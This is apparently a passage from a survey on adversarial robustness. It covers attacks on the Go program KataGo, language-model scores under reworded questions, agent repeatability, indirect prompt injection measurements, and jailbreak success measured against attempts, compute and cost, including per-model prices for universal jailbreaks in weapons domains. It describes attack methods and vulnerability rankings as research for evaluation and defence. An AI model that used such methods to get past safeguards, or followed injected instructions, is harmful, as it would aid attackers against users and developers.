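The first test is human robustness. A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill who took over from it during a game could not consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, even if an all-knowing observer chose the moments to take over. The person doesn't have the benefit of hindsight. KataGo fails this test against the cyclic attack, since an amateur who took over at the right move would save the ring.

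A Go program's training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an opponent that wins at least a stated share of games against it while using no more computation per move. Researchers can only find upper bounds on this amount, because an attack that needs less computation may always exist. The computation used to train the program is one such bound for a 50% win rate, since a second program trained in the same way would win half the games. An attacker who can copy the program's weights needs no training to reach 50%. Training-compute robustness measures how difficult an attack is, as the number of attempts can for attacks on language models.

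Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. The natural baseline is how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. A program is not robust in this sense if it needs much more additional search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy.

### Training on attack positions

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The table shows their main results, together with Wang and colleagues' results for the undefended program. The attacker's computation is given as a share of the victim's and includes the training of any earlier adversary that the attacker started from. All attackers used 600 search steps per move.

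| Victim | Victim's search steps | Attacker's computation | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, undefended | 10 million | 10% | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, attack positions | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo December 2023, attack positions | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, attack positions | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, attack positions | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
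| KataGo May 2024, attack positions | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022. He started a small share of self-play games, 0.08% at first and a few tenths of a percent later, from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network that used only 32 search steps. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 steps.

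The December 2023 network had over three times as much of this training, but a new cyclic adversary still won 65% of games against it at 4,096 steps. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 steps with a "gift attack", which needs no ring. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position.

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the two adversaries' win rates fell to 3% and 0%, but a third adversary then won 75% of games at 4,096 steps with a larger ring. Its training used 9% as much computation as the network's, most of it inherited from earlier adversaries. The additional training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the network's total. An attacker who already has an adversary for an older version can therefore train a new one with very little additional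 computation.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In each round of the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo on 82% self-play and 18% games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it trained on when using 256 search steps. After nine rounds, the final adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps.

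All nine adversaries attacked rings, which differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. A person who knows how to stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but what KataGo learned from one attack helped it little against the next.

The researchers also trained two adversaries against only the final version of the victim. These won 81% and 91% of games at 512 steps, again by capturing rings. They searched slightly more than the victim in those games, but this doesn't explain their success, since each still won at least 13% of games with no search.

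This training also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play, even though such a trade-off isn't inherent to Go. The 2022 version beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 search steps.

### A vision transformer in place of convolutions

Wu had suggested that the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network. Its small filters might lead it to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that could fail on a large ring. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead. With 65,536 search steps, it played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals.

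The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 steps without further training. An adversary trained specifically against the transformer won 78% at 65,536 steps. The attacker's additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% as much as the transformer's own training, which took only 563. The experiment is good evidence that transformers share the weakness, but not that exploiting it takes little compute when the transformer has had as much training as KataGo.

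Architecture may still affect how severe the weakness is. At equal playing strength, the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable than a convolutional network the researchers trained the same way. They also cite ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs that resisted cyclic positions better than a convolutional network but remained vulnerable. A much deeper transformer might do better. However, their transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11 × 11 board, where it had less distance to cover. Black was winning, but the program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break the ring reduced this to 1.7%.

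A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, dropped the convolution explanation after this result and suggested that the traps lie too many moves ahead. Wang and colleagues' data partly support this. The capture came about 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it when KataGo used 1,600 search steps, and about 8.4 moves after when it used ten million. But Wang and colleagues also broke rings by changing one or two stones, without affecting which groups were safe or what the best move was. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and changed positions very differently, so the length of the trap can't be the whole explanation.

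### Self-play and a lack of variety

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Two copies of a program have the same weaknesses, so if neither can attack a ring, neither learns to defend one. In their experiments, training made the transformer and the comparable convolutional network stronger but also more vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues also found that their adversary did better against later versions of KataGo than against a much weaker early one. They suggest that the early version escaped some attacks simply because it made unnecessary defensive moves.

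These results are direct evidence against the idea that average skill brings robustness. They don't prove that self-play causes the vulnerability, because the two teams attacked only programs trained through self-play and no comparable program trained another way.

Results from other games are mixed. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports on a coin-collecting game in which an agent's reward depends partly on what the other agent does. A policy trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversary that looked for the policy's weaknesses while still playing sensibly for its own reward. The policy relied on both agents moving around each other clockwise.

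In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), by contrast, self-play made an agent called Solly harder to exploit. Solly learned a small three-player version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker using a self-play method designed to approach an equilibrium. An opponent trained to exploit Solly won about 1.0 units per round early in Solly's training, but only about 0.25 later. A better opponent might win more, so 0.25 is a lower bound on how exploitable Solly was at that point. The game is far smaller than Go, but the result suggests that the type of self-play matters.

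A program can also lose to a weak player without being exploitable. In Fog of War chess, where players can't see the whole board, a strong player has to vary its moves unpredictably and accept some risk. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a superhuman program, Obscuro, that can occasionally lose within a few moves to anyone, because it aims for equilibrium play and doesn't adapt to weak opponents. In Go both players see everything, and KataGo lost to the cyclic adversary in most games, so bad luck can't explain the result.

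Tseng and colleagues' other main explanation is a lack of variety in the attacks used for training. They found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect against all of them. Their nine rounds provided only nine closely related attacks, and training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. Methods that find weaknesses with less computation would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a game-playing agent does badly, without training an adversary.

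As with image classifiers, testers may have to adapt their attacks to each defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for agents against 432 versions of one learned attack, and found that the strongest 5% of those versions overlapped little from one defence to another.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these attacks, says that KataGo may have one or two bugs that more training can remove, or that there may always be another exploit to find. Most of the successful attacks target rings, which fits the first possibility. But almost a year and a half of training on such positions did not remove that weakness, and the gift attack exploits a different one.

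### Costlier attacks and stronger defences

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The original adversary won 72% of games when KataGo used ten million search steps, while the best results against the two defended convolutional programs were 56% and 42% when they used only 65,536 steps. The two adversaries trained only against the final victim won 4% and 5% of games when it used 4,096 steps. The gift attack also became much weaker beyond about 1,000 steps. A defended program with plenty of search is therefore safer to use than the 2022 version.

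But the strongest adversaries still pass Tseng and colleagues' test of inference compute, because each defended program needs more extra search to beat them than to beat a fixed copy of itself. An adversary's low win rate against a program using high search may also just mean that the adversary needs more training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked against high search. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. After studying that adversary's games, Pelrine needed only three attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 steps.

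KataGo has continued to improve since May 2024, and its newer networks may be more robust. KataGo's release notes for May 2026, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training transformers but no change aimed at cyclic attacks. This is little evidence about current vulnerability, because Wu's defence works by training new networks, which the project publishes separately from the software.

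Greater skill may still make a program robust if its play becomes almost perfect, because it would then leave opponents little to exploit. Tseng and colleagues' adversaries never won with their usual attacks on boards smaller than 11 × 11, and Wu considers 8 × 8 Go tentatively solved. The adversaries trained on few games on boards that small, so other attacks may exist. On the full board, KataGo can be far better than any person and still be far from perfect.

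## Language-model benchmark scores when the questions are altered

A language model, which is a neural network that reads and produces text, is usually tested on a fixed list of questions. Its benchmark score is the share it answers correctly in one particular wording. To measure how much the score depends on that wording, testers ask each question in several versions with the same right answer. Most of these tests don't search for versions that make a particular model fail, so they are milder than the attacks on image classifiers and Go programs.

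### Three scores over several versions of a question

Suppose a tester writes k versions of every question, such as the original, a polite one and one with an irrelevant sentence. Three scores summarise the results:

- The mean score is the accuracy averaged over all the versions.
- The worst-version score is the accuracy on whichever version has the lowest accuracy, for example when every question contains the irrelevant sentence.
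- The all-versions score is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every version.

The all-versions score corresponds to robust accuracy because it is based on the most harmful version of each question. If the list of versions is short, the tester can compute the score exactly by trying them all, but it doesn't cover wordings outside the list.

The all-versions score can be much lower than the other two. Suppose every version scores a, so that each fails on a share 1 − a of the questions. If all the versions fail on the same questions, the all-versions score is a. If they fail on different questions, the failures add up to k(1 − a). Therefore

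max(0, 1 − k(1 − a)) ≤ all-versions score ≤ a.

If a model scores 95% on each of ten versions of a benchmark, its all-versions score (the share of questions it answers correctly in every version) can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If failures in different versions are independent, it is about 60%. The mean and worst-version scores are 95% in every case. Adding versions can lower the all-versions score but never raise it, so the same model tends to score lower on a test with 20 rewordings than on one with five.

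### Rewording the questions

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. A language model wrote several rewordings of each question, and automatic checks removed those that seemed to change its meaning. The tested models answered without random sampling, so that differences between a model's answers to versions of the same question came from the wording.

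The table shows results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Sizes for the Qwen3 and Llama models are in billions of weights (B). "Reasoning" means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Original wording | Mean score | All-versions score | Right in at least one version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% |
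| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 30.9% | 28.8% | 15.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20.4% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.4% | 49.9% | 31.9% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning | 81.8% | 80.3% | 69.8% | 87.6% |

For all seven, the mean score is within four points of the original score, but the all-versions score is 12 to 21 points below the original. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. Of the questions it got right in the original wording, the 0.6B model also answered every reworded version correctly for 42%, compared with 67% for the 8B model and 68% for the 32B model. With reasoning, the 32B model's figure rose to 85%, although that result covers 275 questions instead of 388.

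A stable average can also hide changes that cancel out. Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA with the original wording as with a majority vote over the versions, yet the outcome changed on 23% of the questions. About half of those changes were between right and not right, and the rest were between a wrong answer and no answer.

*PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse stored information about a user, offers some evidence that newer models' scores are stable when questions are reworded. It reports that rewording 50 test cases changed one of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rates from 36% to 34% and left one of GPT-5.2's at 52%. But these are totals, so they don't show whether the same cases failed both times.

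Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. They tested eight models with 7 to 34 billion weights on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, rewording each problem 20 times on average. The 32 kinds of rewording included polite phrasing, a story about a farmer or a chef, a layout like computer code, and extra blank space. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording and 38.2% across all versions.

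The number of versions explains part of that fall. Thirteen rewordings that each caused wrong answers on a different 4.3% of the problems would be enough to produce it. Thakur and colleagues also did not have people check the rewordings. The most damaging kind, which splits a problem into a series of smaller questions, made 48.9% of previously correct answers wrong. In their printed example, the original problem asks for the total thickness of four books, but the split version appears to omit the thicknesses. If so, Phi-4 was right to reply that it had too little information.

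Adding blank space can't change a problem's meaning, but it made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, so some of the effect is real. Its size is also uncertain for another reason: Thakur and colleagues measured 48.0% for Qwen3-8B on the original GSM8K problems, while Faghih and colleagues measured 93.2%. A difference that large suggests a problem with how one of the teams ran or marked the model.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that the strongest models depend most on wording, because they lose far more from rewording than they gain. Much of this imbalance follows from their high starting scores, since a model that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points but lose up to 95.

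Direct comparisons suggest that the problem is smaller in newer models but has not disappeared. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) reports that GPT-5-nano lost 2.2% of its original accuracy with polite wording and 6.9% with random changes of wording. Gemma-2-2B, an older and smaller model, lost 18.6% and 35.7%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on five rewordings of every task. The newest models were generally somewhat less sensitive to wording, but models still differed greatly.

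### Faulty rewordings and memorised questions

An altered question tests robustness only if the right answer stays the same. Faghih and colleagues asked people to check about 1,250 rewordings. On GSM8K, the human and automatic judgements agreed for 92.4% of rewordings. If the other 7.6% were faulty and spread randomly across problems, nearly half of the problems with eight rewordings each would have at least one faulty version. Even a perfect model could then get a low score on a measure that requires a correct answer to every version.

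Faulty rewordings could also explain the whole fall in the mean score on GSM8K. All 13 models, from the weakest to the strongest, lost between 3 and 7 points. A majority vote over the versions of each question recovered most of the loss for the stronger models. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wording, 89.7% on average and 93.6% by majority vote, as one would expect if a few faulty rewordings caused the loss.

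Faghih and colleagues also applied a stricter filter, keeping only rewordings that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised agreement with human judgments to about 97.7%. The share of problems on which GPT-4.1's majority outcome differed from its original outcome then fell from 3.1% to 2.0% (from about 30 problems to 20). For Llama-3 8B, the share barely changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. This again suggests that the weaker model's instability is mostly genuine, while a good part of the stronger model's came from flawed rewordings in the test.

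The paper's tables also give two different all-versions scores for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, 70.0% and 87.2%. The TruthfulQA scores are better evidence of fragility, because they are consistent between tables and people agreed with 98% of the automatic judgements on that benchmark.

Some alterations are harmless to a human reader but damage a model's output for a mechanical reason. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that splitting words in programming tasks made scores collapse almost completely. The models copied the split words into their code, which then failed to run even though its logic was sound. This weakness still matters for anyone who types carelessly.

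Memorisation is another possible cause of a fall in score. Popular benchmarks are public, so their questions and answers may be in a model's training data. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses two kinds of alteration to separate memory from skill. One rewords a problem but keeps its answer, and the other changes the numbers so that the answer changes too. A model that has only memorised the old answer will fail when the numbers change, even if it answers the reworded problem correctly.

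Faghih and colleagues argue that memorisation isn't the only cause, because rewording also helps. GPT-4.1's majority vote across rewordings was right on 22% of the GSM8K problems that it got wrong in the original wording. Memorising the original can't explain those gains, though it could explain some of the losses. The majority-vote score limits how many. If GPT-4.1 had needed the exact wording to recall many answers, it would have failed most rewordings of those problems, and its majority-vote score would have dropped by more than the 0.4 points it did. But a memorised answer may survive rewording, so only changing the numbers can rule out memorisation.

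### Irrelevant text in mathematics problems

An older test adds a sentence that doesn't affect the answer. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives an example from work by Shi and colleagues in 2023. In the original problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's current age, which is 24. The altered version adds that twenty years ago, Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica. A model that solved the original failed the altered version. The added sentence implies that the father was 14 when Claire was born, so even a careful reader might pause over it.

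The best-known result comes from GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark that Mirzadeh and colleagues built from GSM8K. According to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026), adding an irrelevant clause to a question lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns instead of reasoning. A milder explanation is that a model may have learned to use every number in the calculation, because nearly every number in school problems matters. Either way, the model gives a wrong answer to a question it can otherwise solve.

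In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on harder problems, from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after applying 13 fixed alterations to the text. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average and up to 100% under some alterations. Part of the loss came from how the altered text was split into the units a model processes. The alterations therefore test whether a model can decode unusual text as well as whether it can do the mathematics, so the losses are not directly comparable with those from an irrelevant sentence.

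Golikov and colleagues also gave models several unrelated problems one after another. Open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters did worse on the later problems, which suggests that a model's earlier work can interfere with its later answers. This test is closer to ordinary use than scrambled text is, since people often ask many questions in one conversation.

Letting a model write and run code does not seem to help. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) finds that two such methods, which had improved scores on fixed benchmarks, did not make models more robust when the problems varied. Running code prevents arithmetic errors, but it does not correct a model's misreading of the problem.

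### Altered medical questions

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested five language models on medical decisions, such as whether a patient should see a clinician, after changing the patient's gender or the tone of the message. MedGemma, a medical model, lost an average of 2.4 points of accuracy when the tone changed and 3.3 points when the gender changed. Llama's average barely changed with tone. Both models started from low scores, so they had less accuracy to lose. A patient's gender, unlike the tone of the message, can change the right advice for some complaints.

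*CLEAR* (2026) reports much larger drops in accuracy when noise and ambiguity make medical questions harder. The table shows accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, in the first and last of four settings.

| Model | First setting | Last setting | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 43.3% | 7.1% | 36.2 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 68.3% | 13.1% | 55.2 points |
| Qwen-3 4B | 66.8% | 30.8% | 36.0 points |
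| Qwen-3 32B | 70.9% | 39.4% | 31.5 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 85.7% | 65.0% | 20.7 points |

Model family predicts the drop in accuracy better than model size does. Gemma-3 27B started close to Qwen-3 32B but ended with a third of its accuracy. Llama-3.1 8B outscored Llama-3.1 70B in the first setting, 85.7% to 76.8%. A larger model in the same family usually has more medical knowledge, so these scores probably also reflect how each model handles the question format.

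### Repeated runs of the same task

A model may succeed once and fail the next time even when the question is unaltered, because most systems choose words partly at random. This matters most for agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. If an agent succeeds at a given task with probability θ, it succeeds in all k independent runs with probability θᵏ. The measure pass^k is the average of θᵏ over tasks.

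Agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k scores. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of runs. If it has the same 10% chance of failing every task, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If it always fails one task in ten and always succeeds on the rest, pass^8 is 90%.

τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced the measure. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recalls that GPT-4o succeeded there in 61% of single runs on retail tasks, but in all eight runs on only 25%. Had its failures been equally likely on every task, the second figure would have been about 2%.

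*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked whether each run left the company's records in exactly the right state.

| Model | Success per run | Tasks solved in all 20 runs | Tasks never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 (47.5%) | 106 |
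| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 (25.2%) | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 (45.6%) | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 (13.4%) | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 (7.5%) | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate per run, but GPT-6 Astra solved over three times as many tasks on every run it was given. Its failures are concentrated on certain tasks, while Kimi-K3's are spread over most tasks. A company could test GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks and learn which ones not to give it. Retrying would help more with Kimi-K3, provided that someone can identify bad results and undo them.

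Faulty tasks can also make failures look concentrated, because a model fails a task with a wrong answer key in every run. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Faulty tasks are unlikely to explain most of GPT-6 Astra's failures here, however. Kimi-K3 solved all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once, so it solved at least 116 of the 147 that GPT-6 Astra never solved.

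Another language model played the customer and phrased its messages differently in each run, so Li and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording and randomness together.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy had risen much more. Their measure of consistent outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of five runs that succeed. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, which may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the leading closed models have since become more repeatable, but those for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B show that a high success rate still doesn't guarantee repeatability.

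### Agents that read hostile instructions

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in web pages, emails or documents that an agent may read, hoping the agent will follow those instructions instead of the user's. The user is honest here, unlike someone who tries to get content that a model refuses to give.

Two measures matter. Attack success is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Task success under attack is the share in which it still completes the user's task, and subtracting it from ordinary task success gives the agent's robustness gap. *INFUSE* (2026) reports both for several models on 40 tasks, with another language model as the judge:

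| Model | Task success, no attack | Task success under attack | Robustness gap | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.0% | 52.6% | 22.4 points | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.5% | 62.6% | 14.9 points | 33.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely followed the attacker's instructions, but its performance on ordinary tasks fell more. It may have stopped work or warned the user when it noticed the injected text, which some users would prefer to a finished task. The absolute scores depend heavily on how the tasks are marked. When marked by executable tests, GPT-4o-mini completed only 37.5% of tasks without an attack and 31.7% under attack.

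An agent can also withstand an attack because it can't do what the attacker wants. *Harness Matters* (2026) separates this inability from resistance by pairing each attack on a web agent with a harmless task of the same difficulty. If an attacker tries to make the agent download a file, for example, the harmless task is an open request to download one. The agent gets credit for resisting only if it fails the attack task and completes the harmless one.

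Defences can also lower task success. Some detectors discard any tool output that looks suspicious, including data the user's task needs. *PIPETTE* (2026) compares defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. Without an attack, the open model Qwen3.6-27B completed 93.8% of tasks with no defence, 92.8% with the paper's method and 84.5% with a rival one. Under attacks that adapted to the agent's responses, the paper's method lowered task success from 97.5% to between 87.5% and 90%. Those percentages fit a sample of 40 tasks, so the loss may be only three or four tasks.

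Newer models resist older attacks well. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports low attack success on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, for GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 even without an added defence. Results on newer attacks vary widely between models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tested 22 models on long office tasks with attacks based on recent real incidents. Attack success ranged from 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5, with GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in showing that attacks work, and these figures don't show how often the models completed their tasks.

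A new model can be much more or much less vulnerable to attack than its predecessor from the same developer. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An agent's developer therefore has to test it against hostile content again after upgrading it to a more capable model.

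## Language-model safeguards: success by number of attempts and cost

The attacker is sometimes the user, rather than someone who hides instructions in a web page to turn an agent against an honest user. Such a user wants help that the developer intends the model to withhold, such as instructions for making a weapon. Developers train models to refuse these requests, and many add filters that check users' messages and the model's responses. A jailbreak is any technique that gets past these safeguards.

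MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports a direct equivalent of the robustness gap for language models. Its "Resilience Gap" is the share of responses that are safe without an attack minus the share that are safe under well-known public jailbreaks.

That figure describes one set of attacks, each tried a fixed number of times. Someone attacking an image classifier has to keep the change to the image small, but a jailbreaker can write anything and is limited mainly by time, money and the number of attempts. The worst case for a safeguard is therefore a curve showing how the chance of a jailbreak grows as the attacker uses more of these.

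### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The same formula gave the odds for an attacker who submits random changes to an image. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the safeguard, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A tester who tries each harmful request once would report that the safeguard blocks 99% of them.

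The average success rate doesn't determine the curve, because the model resists some requests better than others. The table shows the share of requests broken in three cases that all have an average success rate of 1% per attempt.

| Attempts per request | Every request has a 1% chance | Half have 2%, half have 0% | One in 100 always works, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
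| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 1% |

Putting the average into the formula gives the first column, the highest of the three. Differences between requests can only lower the result, because further attempts at requests that never work add no successes. A tester has to try the same requests many times to find the real curve.

The formula can also underestimate attack success, because attackers learn from refusals. Cisco's *proprietary problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several turns. Single-message attacks succeeded at similar rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but over several turns the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. Cisco sells security products, and not all of its results show an increase. Attacks on three Amazon models succeeded less often over several turns than with a single message.

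If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker spends c/p on average to get one success, or $10 for ten-cent attempts with a 1% chance. If some requests never work, the average cost over all requests is infinite. A more useful figure is the spending at which the safeguard has failed on a stated share of requests.

### Risk plotted against compute

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure spending as the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. They ran three classes of attack on ten open models with up to 8 billion weights:

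- Gradient-based attacks use the model's weights to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. Each step takes over a hundred passes through the model.
- Rewriting attacks use a second language model to revise the request after each refusal.
- Template attacks pick from a fixed stock of known disguises and are the cheapest.

Each attack had up to ten steps for each of 200 harmful requests. An automated judge checked the answer after every step, and the attack stopped when the judge classified an answer as harmful. The risk-compute curve plots the cumulative share of requests that produced a harmful answer against the average computation used per request. The summary measure is the computation at which that share reaches half.

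The table shows this figure, in trillions of operations, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. It also gives the share of requests for which the attack succeeded within ten steps.

| Weights | Gradient: compute to 50% | Gradient: broken in 10 steps | Template: compute to 50% | Template: broken in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
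| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient-based attack needs 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest, and the template attack needs 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation but poorly against those that need little.

The two multiples exaggerate that contrast because they mix how hard a model is to fool with how much compute it takes to run. A pass through a model with N weights takes about 2NL operations for a text of L tokens (the units of text a model processes). A gradient step therefore takes about 14 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, and much of the 20-fold rise would occur even if both were equally easy to fool. The template figure also includes the judge, an 8-billion-weight model that takes the same compute to run whatever the target.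 The success rates avoid this problem and still support the conclusion. After ten steps, the gradient-based attack's success rate was 26 percentage points lower on the largest model than on the smallest, while the template attack's was only 5 points lower.

Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to one class of attack while protecting it against another. The next table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, again by the share of requests broken within ten steps.

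| Attack class | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% |
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% |
| Template | 86% | 83% |

Ehghaghi and colleagues' explanation is that the extra training used natural-language attacks, while gradient-based attacks produce text unlike anything in that training. That would match the image classifiers that resist changes measured in the norm they were trained on but fail against changes measured in another. Under the rewriting attack, the original model did better when the attacker had little computation, and the safety-trained model did better when the attacker had more. A test at a single small computation budget would therefore have favoured the wrong model for anyone who expects persistent attackers.

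Later training can also undo earlier safety gains. Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights, has a public version from each stage of its training. The template attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the model had learned to imitate good answers, 67% after training on people's preferences between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

Some attacks' success rates level off as computation increases. Attack texts built on a 0.5-billion-weight model broke 15% of requests when the researchers reused them on Qwen3-8B, a model not used to build them. Most of that success came in the first few steps, and further computation added little, as one would expect if a minority of requests are easy to break and the rest can't be broken by that attack. For the safety-trained model, the computation needed to break half the requests varied about fivefold between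 categories of harm.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten-step attacks on small open models, which gives little evidence about how a large commercial model behind several filters would withstand a thousand attempts. They also did not test attacks designed for a particular defence, so their curves probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

### The price of a reusable jailbreak

A serious attacker wants a method that works on whatever they ask next. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI, 2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It defines this as a single attack that succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in one domain. The test set has 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

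In July 2026, researchers tested flagship models from four developers. They assembled 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced attacker chose another 500 combinations. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests, and then tried those that passed again on the full set of 72.

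| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

About 6% of random combinations were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 77% of an expert's combinations. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to a particular model.

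The last two rows are lower limits that depend on how much testing FAR.AI did. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share that would work is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, so an attacker searching the same way should expect to try more than 300 before finding one. Timm and colleagues convert this kind of bound into dollars, so the true cost could be slightly above $14,000 or unlimited. The same limit applies to biology for all four models, since random search found no universal biological jailbreak even for Grok 4.5.

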